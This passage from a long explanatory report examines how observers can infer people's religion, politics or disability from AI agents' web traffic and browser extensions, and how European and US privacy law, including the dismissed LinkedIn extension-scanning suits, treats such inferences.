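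The prompts make the results harder to apply to real people. The researchers asked for questions that reflected the chosen traits, and these traits usually scored higher than the others. A real person might go a week without asking anything related to their religion. But traits the researchers had not chosen often still scored above 0.5, and a real observer could collect data for much longer than a week.

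The observer also has to link the sessions to one user, for example by internet address. A household's requests may all appear under the same address. If Dana researches canvassing and her brother researches fasting, the network operator could mistake them for one person.

### Hiding an agent's traffic

The researchers tested two ways to weaken the attack. One was to run decoy prompts alongside the real one, so that the observer sees a mixture of domains. A single decoy reduced the score for the user's goal from 0.77 to 0.61, and five reduced it to 0.57. Mixing all the domains in random order worked less well, with a score of 0.65 for five decoys.

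To protect the user's traits, the software generated a fictional profile that differed from the user's and wrote decoys to match that profile. The benefit depended heavily on the type of trait.

| Type of trait | Median score without decoys | With decoys | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Occupation | 0.898 | 0.679 | −24.3% |
| Demographics, including religion and disability | 0.444 | 0.408 | −8.1% |
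| Psychology, including political views | 0.525 | 0.503 | −4.2% |
| Habits and lifestyle | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0% |

The paper reports that its defences made the attack 29% less effective on average, but decoys protected the groups of traits that include religion, politics and disability much less well. Decoys also require extra time and internet traffic. A decoy that suggests another religion could be dangerous in a country that persecutes followers of that religion.

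The other defence is to visit fewer revealing sites, for example by using Wikipedia or what the model already knows. The researchers simulated this by keeping only some of the domains. With 10% kept, the score for inferring the user's goal fell to 0.61, while a language model rated the agent's final report almost as highly as before. With 2% kept, the score fell to 0.35, but the report was noticeably worse. Developers could make agents visit far fewer sites without much loss of quality, although one visit to a mosque's website may still reveal more about the user than fifty visits to general sites would.

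Encrypting domain name lookups removes one source of evidence, but the opening message of a connection may still contain the name unless the browser and the website both support a newer method of hiding it. A VPN hides the domains from the broadband company or the café's Wi-Fi, but the VPN's operator can see them. Tor routes the connection through several operators so that no single one normally sees both the user and the website, but it is slower and many sites block it.

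An agent that browses from a company's data centre also hides the domains it visits from the user's local network, where only a connection to that company is visible. Dana's broadband provider would then learn little from her agent's research, but the company running the agent would receive her prompts and the pages the agent visited.

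## When European law treats an inference as protected data

Two European laws cover most of the detection methods described so far. The GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data, and the ePrivacy Directive restricts storing and reading information on people's devices. A company that scans for extensions may have to comply with both.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of these laws binds national courts, has not decided a case about installed software. It has ruled on a partner's name, visits to websites and orders for medicine, all of which can indirectly reveal sensitive information. Norwegian authorities have decided two cases about a phone app, but applying the CJEU's rulings to extensions is still a matter of interpretation.

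### Is the list personal data?

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. LinkedIn's scan results meet this definition because members log in under their own names.

It is harder to decide whether data about anonymous visitors is personal. In *Breyer* (2016), the CJEU held that a visitor's changing internet address was personal data for a website that had legal means of finding out whose it was. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that the same records can be personal data for an organisation that can link them to people, but not for a recipient that realistically cannot. A site that keeps only a count of visitors with an image filter therefore holds no personal data. If it keeps Dana's list to recognise her browser next week, it probably does hold personal data, because the GDPR's preamble mentions singling someone out as a way of identifying them.

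Personal data includes guesses about a person. The CJEU held in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam candidate who wanted to see his marked script, that opinions and assessments about a person are personal data. If a company labels Dana "probably Muslim", she can ask for a copy of the label and have it corrected if it is wrong.

### Did the site read something from the device?

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, covers more than cookies (Hunton, *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice and consent*). It requires consent for storing information on a user's device and for "the gaining of access to information already stored" there. Consent is not required for transmitting a communication or for anything strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. The CJEU held in *Planet49* (2019) that the rule applies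 even if the information is not personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators. In its final guidelines on the scope of Article 5(3), the EDPB (2024) expanded on an earlier opinion about device fingerprinting. Under the guidelines, a script that makes a browser send back information from the device is a clear case of access, no matter who put the information there.

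Under this reading, Article 5(3) covers a request for an extension's file, because the file is on Dana's computer and the site's script makes her browser try to load it and report the result. Whether it covers checking the page for changes is less clear, because the site wrote the page. But the altered copy exists only in Dana's browser, and the EDPB counts information as stored even if a device holds it only briefly in memory. Article 5(3) does not apply to a broadband company that notes which servers her phone contacts, because the company reads nothing from the phone. However, the directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications.

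The guidelines do not bind courts. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule in the ePrivacy* (2023) calls their reading of "storage", "information" and "access" very wide and warns of unintended consequences. A court that agreed might exclude page changes from the cookie rule. It would have more difficulty excluding file requests, because their only purpose is to find out what is on the device.

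A site that scans without consent has to rely on an exception. LinkedIn could argue that members have asked for a secure service and that it needs to find scraping tools to provide one. Regulators accepted in 2012 that some security cookies need no consent, such as those that detect repeated failed logins. But LinkedIn serves Firefox users without running the scan in their browsers, which makes it difficult to show that the scan is strictly necessary.

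### What the CJEU has said about indirect disclosure

Article 9 of the GDPR protects data "revealing" religious beliefs or political opinions and data "concerning" health. An extension ID contains none of this information, so an observer has to infer it.

The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called OT, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The national ethics commission published these declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. It found that one director had broken the law by not filing a declaration. The CJEU held that publishing a partner's name was processing special category data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. According to De Bandt's *The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the notion of special*, the Court applied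 the same principle to data that could indirectly disclose political opinions or trade union membership.

Anyone can similarly look up an extension by its ID and deduce what its user probably believes. The deduction in OT was unusually reliable, though. A man who names his husband reveals more about his sexual orientation than someone with a party's canvassing app reveals about their politics, since the app's user might be a journalist.

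*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) dealt with weaker clues. Germany's competition authority had forbidden Meta to link Facebook users' accounts to data from other websites and apps without the users' consent. A German court asked the CJEU about visits to gay dating sites, political parties' sites and health sites. The CJEU held that collecting such visits and linking them to an account counts as processing special category data if this can reveal protected information about the user or anyone else. This applies even if the information is wrong or Meta was not trying to obtain it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Meta's data met the test.

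LinkedIn's scan closely resembles Meta's practice, since both attach a clue about religion, politics or health to an account. An extension may be a better clue than a website visit, because people sometimes visit a party's website out of curiosity but usually keep an extension because they use it.

The Meta ruling also holds that if a company collects data together and cannot separate the items at the time, Article 9 applies to the whole set as soon as one item is sensitive. LinkedIn could easily separate its data because each extension has its own entry in the code. The company could delete the entry for the Muslim image filter and still look for scraping tools.

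In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist used Amazon to sell medicines that were restricted to pharmacies but did not require a prescription. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' consent to process their health data. The CJEU agreed that the orders contained health data. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, a link between the product, its medical use and an identifiable person was enough. The Court required only a certain degree of probability that the customer would take the medicine. An order for a relative could also reveal health data if it identified the relative.

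The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Szpunar, had proposed a narrower test. HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops as a consequence* reports that he wanted courts to decide whether the content of the data and all the circumstances supported a conclusion about someone's health with some certainty. He noted that people often buy such medicines to keep at home or for somebody else. The Court based its broader view on the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection, which the Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch mocks as the all-purpose weapon of data protection law.

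Software for disabled people fits the Lindenapotheke test well, because an observer can link the program to the condition it helps with and to its user. The GDPR's preamble also includes disability in its description of health data. The table applies the three rulings to some of the software discussed earlier, assuming the observer can identify the user. No court has ruled on any of these examples.

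| What the observer has | Is it likely to be special category data? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for images forbidden in Islam | Yes | The filter has a religious purpose |
| A party's canvassing app | Yes | Most users probably support the party, and a wrong guess still counts |
| An active screen reader | Yes | It exists mainly for people who cannot see the screen well |
| A font for people with dyslexia | Probably | Teachers and designers also install it |
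| An extension that hides all political posts | Probably not | It suggests no particular opinion |
| The reduced-motion setting | Unclear | Many people turn it on for reasons unrelated to health |
| An ad blocker | No | It has no link to a protected trait |
| The label "likely Democrat", based on shopping and game apps | Yes | The label itself names a political opinion |

The CJEU has not given a percentage for "a certain degree of probability". In the earlier example, the chance that an extension's user held a faith was 72% or 34%. Either figure might be enough, since the CJEU did not require the pharmacist to know how many customers bought medicines for themselves. But a court could also decide that an inference with a 34% chance of being right doesn't reveal anything.

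### Which exceptions could apply?

Article 9 has ten exceptions, but few of them suit a company that scans for software. Explicit consent is the most likely to apply. There is no exception for a company's legitimate interests, which can justify the use of ordinary personal data under Article 6, or for the need to carry out a contract with the user.

Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the user about a specific purpose. The passage on browser add-ons in LinkedIn's privacy policy contains no request for consent. Even a click on "Accept all" would be weak evidence that someone had agreed to reveal their religion.

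Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU held in the Meta case that merely visiting a website does not make the visit public. By the same reasoning, installing an extension does not make the installation public, though reviewing the extension in the store under a real name might.

### The Norwegian cases about Grindr

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. In *Administrative Fine Against Grindr LLC* (2021), the Norwegian Data Protection Authority fined Grindr, a dating app for LGBTQ people, NOK 65 million (about €6.5 million) for sharing users' data with advertising partners. The data included an App ID, which showed that the person was using Grindr.

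Grindr lost before Norway's Privacy Appeals Board in 2023 and the Oslo District Court in 2024. On 21 October 2025 the Borgarting Court of Appeal dismissed its latest appeal, according to PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5m Grindr fine for data sharing violations*. The judges held that the App ID was information about users' sexual relations and sexual orientation. The Norwegian digitalisation ministry's report to parliament, *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026), records the dismissal and mentions no further appeal.

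The court also rejected Grindr's argument that users had consented. Users had to accept the whole privacy policy, at least seven and a half pages long, before they could use the app. Grindr replied that they could have paid for a version without data sharing, but the court found that the sharing began as soon as they accepted the policy, before they could reach the paid options.

In October 2026 the Norwegian regulator fined Xandr, a company that had received the data, NOK 92 million (about €8.5 million) for conduct between 2018 and 2020. Xandr, which Microsoft now owns, ran automatic auctions of advertising space. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Xandr had processed at least users' advertising IDs, their IP addresses and the fact that they were using Grindr. The regulator classed these as personal data and as data concerning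 sexual orientation.

Xandr argued that it had followed Grindr's instructions and left it to Grindr to obtain consent. The regulator answered that each company had to check for itself that the consent was valid and covered what the company was doing. Einarsdóttir (2026), in *Rekordgebyr til Microsoft-selskap*, reported that the fine was the regulator's largest so far and that Xandr had three weeks to appeal. Microsoft said that the case concerned events before it bought Xandr, and that the interpretation of legal standards had continued to change since then.

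These decisions bear on the bid requests that prayer apps send. If the name of a gay dating app is data about sexual orientation, the name of a Muslim prayer app is probably data about religion, and every company that receives it may need explicit consent. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) had already argued in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* that real-time ad auctions require consent under both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. They also doubted that the companies could explain the auctions to users clearly enough to satisfy the GDPR. The Norwegian Consumer Council, which brought the complaints, observed that Grindr's users would not even have known that Xandr existed (Kaldestad, 2026, *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint by the Norwegian Consumer*).

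Norwegian decisions do not bind other countries, and Grindr is an easy case because it is aimed at sexual minorities. A court might hesitate over an app with a more mixed group of users.

### Arguments for a narrower reading

A company could argue that an extension ID reveals nothing until someone looks it up. LinkedIn says it does not use its scan to infer anything sensitive. Not using the scan this way would not be enough under the Meta ruling, which treated the company's aim as irrelevant. The Norwegian court also did not require proof that an advertiser had drawn a conclusion about anyone. The argument is stronger if the company never receives the ID. For example, a script could check for scraping tools inside the browser and send back only "found" or "not found".

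Security is a more convincing reason for much of LinkedIn's list, since many of the extensions Reguly tested behaved badly. In the Meta case, the CJEU accepted that network security can be a legitimate interest if the processing is really necessary for it. That interest could justify looking for a scraping tool under Article 6, though the site would still have to satisfy Article 5(3). It does not justify recording a prayer extension, because Article 9 has no general exception for security. A site that found a religious extension stealing data might have to rely on a national law that serves a substantial public interest, or on the exception for legal claims.

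Critics also warn that a broad reading could make almost any data sensitive. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* described the OT ruling as a very broad interpretation of the GDPR. An order for halal meat suggests the buyer's religion, and an order for a large-print book suggests poor eyesight. If shops needed explicit consent for every such order, people would face many more consent requests and probably read fewer of them.

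The rulings have some limits. The medicines in Lindenapotheke had a medical use, and the Meta ruling concerned websites related to a protected subject. Neither makes a shopping app sensitive just because it is slightly more popular with one party's voters. The CJEU has not said where the line between these cases is, and it has shown little sympathy for the practical objection. The broad reading is much more likely to apply to software with an obvious religious, political or medical purpose. If ordinary apps reveal a trait only in combination, Article 9 may apply only when someone combines them.

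### The United Kingdom's approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020, including all three on indirect disclosure.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has distinguished between reasonably certain inferences and educated guesses, which the CJEU has not done. Its guidance in 2025 said that an inference is likely to be special category data if the organisation can make it with reasonable certainty. An educated guess is not, even if it turns out to be right, unless the organisation means to treat someone differently because of it. If an installed extension indicates a 34% chance that someone follows a particular religion, inferring that religion would probably be an educated guess under this guidance. The guess would become special category data if a company used it to choose who sees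 an advertisement for religious books.

The ICO's approach gives companies a clearer rule and puts more weight on how they use the data. But it gives people less protection against a company that stores revealing data and decides later how to use it.

The ICO has been closer to the EDPB on fingerprinting. When Google announced in December 2024 that it would let advertisers use fingerprinting, the ICO called the decision irresponsible. In draft guidance that month, it said the British version of the cookie rule covers the technique. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made the security argument easier by giving examples of access that can be strictly necessary, including protecting information connected with the service and preventing fraud. LinkedIn could argue that members' profiles are such information, but it would still have to show that scanning for each extension was necessary.

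Grindr also faced a UK claim over the sharing of users' HIV status and other sensitive details. It agreed to pay £26 million to settle the case, brought on behalf of 12,000 people, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grindr inngår gigantforlik etter hiv-søksmål* (2026). A settlement sets no precedent, so it leaves open how an English court would treat the mere use of an app.

### Applying the same law to an AI agent

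No European authority appears to have ruled on an AI agent's tool list, so this part is analysis. A tool list attached to an account is personal data. Dana's glucose, prayer and voter tools have obvious medical, religious and political purposes, so their definitions are probably special category data as well. The definition of her skill for formatting documents for screen readers is a more doubtful case, because sighted writers use the skill too.

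The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. Who actually makes the decisions matters more than what a contract calls each party, as Xandr's experience shows.

| Who handles the tool list or the tool's data | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, planning her own meals and prayers | None | The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities |
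| The model provider, serving Dana as a consumer | Controller | It decides how long to keep her requests and whether to train on them |
| The model provider, serving a business | Processor for the business's tasks | The business decides what the agent is for |
| The same provider, searching requests for misuse under its own rules | Usually controller | It chooses the purpose itself |
| The company that runs the glucose server | Usually controller | It decides what to do with the readings |

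Dana's canvassing is probably not a purely personal activity. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the CJEU held that members of a religious community who took notes while preaching from door to door were not exempt from data protection law, and that the community shared responsibility with them. A party that organises door-to-door canvassing is in a similar position. Voters did not agree to anything by answering the door, so Dana cannot consent for them when she connects the party's database to her agent.

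Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive applies if the agent's software runs on Dana's computer and sends the provider a list stored there. Sending the glucose tool's definition is probably necessary if she asks about her blood sugar. Sending it is harder to justify when she asks only to convert a recipe, because the software could have searched her tools locally and sent nothing about glucose. If the list exists only on the provider's servers, Article 5(3) does not cover it, but the GDPR does.

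Deliberately connecting a tool is not in itself explicit consent. If Dana clicks "Connect" under a notice that reads, "Your glucose readings are health data. We will use them only to answer your questions," that could well be explicit consent to that use. If she sees only an "Allow access" button and clicks it, she has agreed to a technical connection, and the provider would struggle to show that she agreed to the use of her health data. Article 9 has no exception for doing what a customer has asked, so the provider probably needs the fuller notice even if it uses the readings only to plan her meals.

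Her consent would not cover training or advertising that the notice did not mention, and she must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. A provider that refused all service unless she agreed to these extra uses would face the same objection as Grindr. The notice should describe the tool list as well as the readings, because the provider receives both.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

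The European Commission has proposed changes to several of these rules. Its November 2025 package would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, and EU laws on data and AI to reduce companies' costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). As of early December 2026, it is still a proposal. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

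The Commission proposed to move the rule on device access into the GDPR wherever reading the device involves personal data. Consent would remain the norm, but with new exceptions, including one for maintaining or restoring the security of a service the person has requested. LinkedIn could rely on this exception with more confidence than on the present ones, though it would still have to show that its scan served security. Under the GDPR, the Irish regulator would normally lead any case against LinkedIn, whereas each country's authority can now act on its own under the ePrivacy Directive.

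The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify anyone from it, even if another company can. This would have made little difference to LinkedIn, which knows its members' names. But it could have helped an advertising company that receives an app's name with an ID it cannot link to anybody. The Council rejected the change. According to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council would keep the existing definition and add standards for data from which a company has removed direct identifiers.

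A leaked draft of the proposal would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait. That would have undone much of the three rulings, and a list of extensions would rarely have qualified for protection. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the package. It kept an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite a company's efforts to avoid collecting them. The exception fits tool definitions poorly because the agent's software sends them on purpose, though a provider might still try to use it.

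The proposal would also make it easier for AI companies to justify using ordinary personal data. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, objects in *AI* (2026) that a draft from the Irish government, which was leading the Council's talks, would presume that a company has a legitimate interest in training or using AI. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the position the governments adopted in October would open up personal data for AI training. A presumption of legitimate interest would help a provider under Article 6, but the provider would still need an exception under Article 9 for Dana's glucose and prayer tools.

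## What United States law protects

The United States has no general federal law like Article 9 of the GDPR. Its federal privacy laws mostly cover particular industries or kinds of record. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. It would protect the glucose readings held by Dana's clinic, but usually not those held by a company whose app she downloaded herself.

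Other federal laws regulate decisions about people rather than the data used to make them. An employer with at least 15 workers may not reject an applicant because of her religion or disability, so a recruiter who turned Dana down over her image filter would probably break the law however he learned of it. Federal law does not stop a private employer from rejecting her over her canvassing app.

A 2024 federal law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and certain other countries, or to companies they control. It covers data that reveal religion or disability, but does not list political opinions. It doesn't stop a broker from selling the same data to an American advertiser.

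### How five states define sensitive data

About twenty states have passed general privacy laws, and Washington has a privacy law for health data. The table applies five of these laws to three programs, assuming the company knows who the user is. It is based on the wording of the laws because no court has ruled on these examples.

| State | Muslim prayer app | Party canvassing app | Extension for dyslexia | Main rule for sensitive data |
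|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably sensitive | Not sensitive | Probably, if the company analyses it for health information | Users can limit how the company uses it |
| Colorado | Yes, if the company uses it to infer religion | Not sensitive | Probably, if the company uses it to infer a condition | The company needs consent |
| Connecticut | Probably sensitive | Not sensitive | Probably, and more clearly since July 2026 | The company needs consent |
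| Maryland | Probably sensitive | Not sensitive | Only if the company uses it to identify the user's health status | The company may use it only if strictly necessary for a service the user requested, and may not sell it |
| Washington | Not covered | Not covered | Probably, if the company uses it to identify the user's health status | The company needs consent unless the data are necessary for a service the user requested |

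All five laws leave out political opinion, possibly because American campaigns depend on voter files, which in many states include voters' registered party. The fact that Dana has the canvassing app still counts as ordinary personal data under the four general laws, so she could ask a company not to sell that information.

Colorado deals with inferences most directly. Its rules treat data as sensitive if a company uses them to indicate someone's religion or health, and give the example of location data showing a visit to a mosque. The company needs consent before making such an inference, with a narrow exception for inferences it deletes within 24 hours and doesn't share.

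California counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who request their data are entitled to the company's own inferences about them. But the right to limit the use of sensitive data does not apply if the company collects the data for purposes other than inferring characteristics. If LinkedIn does not infer sensitive traits, as it says, a Californian could not use this right to limit what it does with a record that they have a prayer extension installed. The CJEU, by contrast, considered the company's purpose irrelevant.

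In July 2025 California's attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website. The state alleged that Healthline had given advertisers the titles of articles people read, including some written for the newly diagnosed. Like an extension's name, such a title suggests an illness without proving that the reader has it.

Connecticut's law already covered health conditions and diagnoses, and since 1 July 2026 it has also explicitly covered disability and treatment. This helps people with dyslexia, which many regard as a learning disability and not an illness. Residents can now request the inferences a company has made about them. The amended law also applies to companies that handle sensitive data about only a few residents, which could include the developer of a small extension.

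Maryland's law, which has applied to companies' use of data since April 2026, is the strictest of the five because consent does not override its limits. A company may not sell data revealing someone's religion even if the person agrees.

Washington State's law covers health information that a company infers from other data. The attorney general's guidance gives the example of a shop that predicts pregnancy from purchases. The prediction is health data, but the purchases are not if the shop never uses them to infer anything about health. A record that someone installed a dyslexia extension could therefore go unprotected until a company uses it to infer that the person has dyslexia.

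LinkedIn might also argue that some of these laws don't apply to its members. Colorado, Connecticut and Maryland exclude people acting in a commercial or employment context, and Colorado specifically excludes job applicants. The argument is weaker for someone who browses LinkedIn at home with a prayer extension installed for personal use.

Individuals can sue under Washington's law. The other four leave enforcement almost entirely to state officials, although Californians can sue over certain data breaches.

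### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, even where no privacy law covers the data. In January 2025 it finalised settlements with two location data brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla.

Gravy, whose leaked files listed thousands of phone apps, claimed to process 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. The FTC alleged that it kept using people's locations after learning that they had not given informed consent. According to the complaint, Gravy drew virtual boundaries around places of worship and events connected with medical conditions, then sold lists of the people who had been there. It also sold inferences about people's religious views, political activities and medical decisions.

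Mobilewalla collected more than 500 million advertising IDs with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020. Much of this data came from advertising auctions, including auctions the company lost. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla sorted people into groups such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. In 2020 the company published an analysis of the race of people who protested over the police killing of George Floyd.

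The settlements bar Gravy and Mobilewalla from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places, including clinics and religious organisations. Gravy's settlement makes exceptions for uses such as national security, and Mobilewalla's list of sensitive places also includes political gatherings. Gravy had to delete its past location data and the products it had made from it, unless it obtained consent or made the data anonymous.

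These bans mainly cover location data. Gravy could not sell a list of people who had visited a mosque, but the name of a prayer app is not location data. Mobilewalla's settlement goes further because it forbids the company to keep data from advertising auctions for any purpose except taking part in them. That would include the app names in bid requests. Neither settlement binds other brokers, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

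The FTC came closer to treating the use of an app as sensitive in its 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online therapy service that paid $7.8 million to settle. The agency alleged that BetterHelp gave advertising companies its users' email addresses. Because people signed up to get therapy, merely identifying someone as a user disclosed something about their mental health. The same reasoning could apply to an app for managing diabetes.

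### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC's position on inferences has since become less certain. Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman in January 2025, had supported parts of the Gravy and Mobilewalla cases as a commissioner, but he objected to the claim that sorting people by sensitive traits is unfair in itself. In his view, the law governs whether people agreed to the collection and sale of their data, but not what a company infers from data it obtained lawfully. By that reasoning, a broker could label someone "likely Muslim" if it had obtained the app list with valid consent.

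The FTC has continued to bring cases about consent. In January 2026 it finalised an order against General Motors for collecting and selling drivers' location and driving data without informed consent. In February 2026 the agency wrote to data brokers about the 2024 law on data sales to foreign adversaries. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating more data brokers like credit reporting companies but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

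In January 2026 California's privacy agency fined Datamasters $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker. The company had sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, and other lists based on political views, but the fine was not for inferring anyone's health or politics. Since August 2026 registered brokers have had to act on deletion requests that Californians submit through a single state website.

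### What the LinkedIn plaintiffs claimed

On 6 April 2026, two California residents, Nicholas Farrell and Jeff Ganan, filed separate proposed class actions against LinkedIn in federal court. Law360's docket lists Farrell's case as *Ferrell v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2026). Law360 reported that both plaintiffs accused LinkedIn of using its work against fraud and scraping as a pretext for secretly scanning extensions.

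In *Ganan v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2026), Ganan, a sales professional in Los Angeles who used LinkedIn in Chrome, argues that checking for thousands of unrelated extensions went further than fighting scraping required. His complaint does not dispute that LinkedIn may fight scraping. He said he had lost control of private information, that the scan had used his computer's resources, and that he had spent about $100 protecting his data and devices.

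He brought six claims, which PPC Land's *LinkedIn hit with class action over hidden browser scan of 6,000 extensions* sets out in detail.

| Legal basis | What it generally prohibits | How Ganan applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting the contents of electronic communications | LinkedIn passed details of the pages he viewed to outside companies |
| California Penal Code, section 631 | Wiretapping and reading messages in transit | The same kind of interception |
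| California Penal Code, section 638.51 | Recording routing information without a court order | LinkedIn attached a fingerprint of his device to later requests |
| California Penal Code, section 502 | Unauthorised access to computers and data | The scanning code got around Chrome's separation of websites from extensions |
| California constitution | Serious invasions of privacy | LinkedIn secretly examined software on his own computer |
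| Intrusion upon seclusion | Highly offensive intrusion into private matters | The same conduct |

None of the six claims relies on the state's definition of sensitive data, which individuals can't enforce in a lawsuit like this. The wiretap claims mainly concern information about the pages Ganan visited, and according to the complaint, the routing claim does not require the extension results to count as the contents of a communication. He could therefore have won on some claims without a ruling on whether LinkedIn may look for a prayer extension. The Section 502 claim and the two privacy claims address the scan more directly.

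Ganan sought $5,000 per violation under California law, on behalf of Chrome users across the country. PPC Land suggests the class could include tens of millions of people. At $5,000 each, ten million violations would come to $50 billion.

Ganan's lawyer, J.R. Howell, said in a press release quoted by PPC Land that the system could identify a user's religion, politics and disability. The complaint mentions these traits in one sentence of its argument that the scan's reach was excessive. That sentence alleges that the scan "could even" collect such information, but does not allege that LinkedIn learned any of it about Ganan.

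### Why the judge dismissed the suits

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A company can break a statute without injuring the person who sues.

Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed both suits on 8 September 2026. His order was three pages long, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With LinkedIn In Privacy Suits Over Browser Scans* (2026). He found that neither man had alleged that he had extensions that conveyed private information to LinkedIn. Ganan, he wrote, "never alleges that he had any extensions installed at all".

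Ganan's complaint had tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the scan tested his browser whether or not he had any of the listed extensions. LinkedIn does learn something from a failed request, but the absence of a religious extension reveals almost nothing about his religion.

The decision resembles other recent rulings. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a federal appeals court found that a woman had no standing to sue over the recording of her activity on a pet supplies website, because the recording had captured nothing embarrassing or otherwise private. Inside Class Actions' *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* (2025) describes how a California court extended this reasoning to device fingerprints. In *Khamooshi v. Politico LLC* (2025), the plaintiffs also complained about the collection of their browsing activity and location, but the US District Court for the Northern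 District of California held that even these allegations did not establish a concrete privacy injury.

Cases involving health websites have gone further. A judge allowed a Nevada resident to pursue a privacy claim over tracking data that LinkedIn allegedly collected from the state's health insurance marketplace, according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Gets Mixed Ruling In Health Privacy Battle* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Health Data Pixel Tracking Suits Dropped by Plaintiffs* (2026) reports that another judge had declined to dismiss suits about LinkedIn's tracking code on several health-related sites, but that the plaintiffs dropped them in May. These rulings suggest that judges are more willing to hear a case when the plaintiff can point to sensitive information about herself, though they don't establish that LinkedIn broke the law.

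### Whether installing an extension exposes it

LinkedIn also argued that people choose to install extensions, which by their nature expose data to websites. McKay reports that Chhabria appeared to agree and suggested this was a fatal flaw in the case.

The argument is stronger for some extensions than others. A person who installs a tool to change LinkedIn's pages can expect LinkedIn to notice the changes, but someone who installs a dyslexia font to read the news has not obviously chosen to tell LinkedIn about it. Few users know that websites can load some of an extension's files. Chrome blocks this access by default, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every extension is meant to be detectable.

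Even a plaintiff with a revealing extension could lose if other judges accept LinkedIn's argument in full. But Chhabria's order does not decide whether LinkedIn's scanning is lawful. Chhabria was deciding whether these two men could sue, and a court without jurisdiction cannot rule on the merits of their claims. Pixel Magazine likewise reports that the dismissal was not an approval of the scan.

### What could happen next

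Chhabria allowed both plaintiffs to amend their complaints, according to MLex's *LinkedIn wins dismissal of US privacy allegations over anti-scraping measures* (2026). Howell said he was considering an appeal or a new suit in California state court, McKay reports. It is unclear whether either plaintiff has since amended, appealed or filed a new suit.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, so a new suit there might avoid the objection that ended the first two. LinkedIn would also have trouble moving it to federal court, because a federal judge who found no standing would normally have to send it back. The plaintiffs would still have to prove their claims.

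A stronger plaintiff would be someone who was logged in to LinkedIn in Chrome while running an extension like PordaAI, the Muslim image filter on LinkedIn's list. A record of her browser's traffic could show that the file request succeeded and that LinkedIn received the extension ID. She would then have to explain why the ID revealed her religion and why a reasonable person would find collecting it highly offensive. She might not have to prove that LinkedIn looked up the ID, but evidence that it did would make her injury much clearer.

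She would also have to answer LinkedIn's argument that members consented. The company could point to its privacy policy's passage on add-ons and to its cookie information, which, according to Ganan's complaint, later named a cookie for catching malicious activity through extensions. That wording is also too general to tell a member what LinkedIn looks for. Still, Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) notes that companies can sometimes defeat privacy claims early by pointing to their policies.

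The wiretap claims need further evidence. Federal law usually lets a company record its own communications with a user, so a plaintiff would normally have to show that an outsider intercepted them. Fairlinked published a request to HUMAN Security, but it contained no extension IDs. LinkedIn's internal records might contain more evidence, but a plaintiff would have to defeat a motion to dismiss before she could expect to see them.

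A class action would be harder still. In the case that Inside Class Actions describes, the court rejected a proposed class partly because many of its members would not have transmitted the information at issue. A class of all Chrome users would have the same problem, since very few of them have an extension as revealing as PordaAI. Limiting the class to people with religious, political or disability-related extensions would solve that problem but greatly reduce the possible damages, which would give law firms less incentive to take the case.

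Suing can also expose what the plaintiff wants to keep private. To show she was injured, she would have to state in a court filing that she had software connected with her religion or disability. Courts sometimes let people sue under initials, as the plaintiffs in the health website cases did, but LinkedIn would still need to know who she was to check its records.
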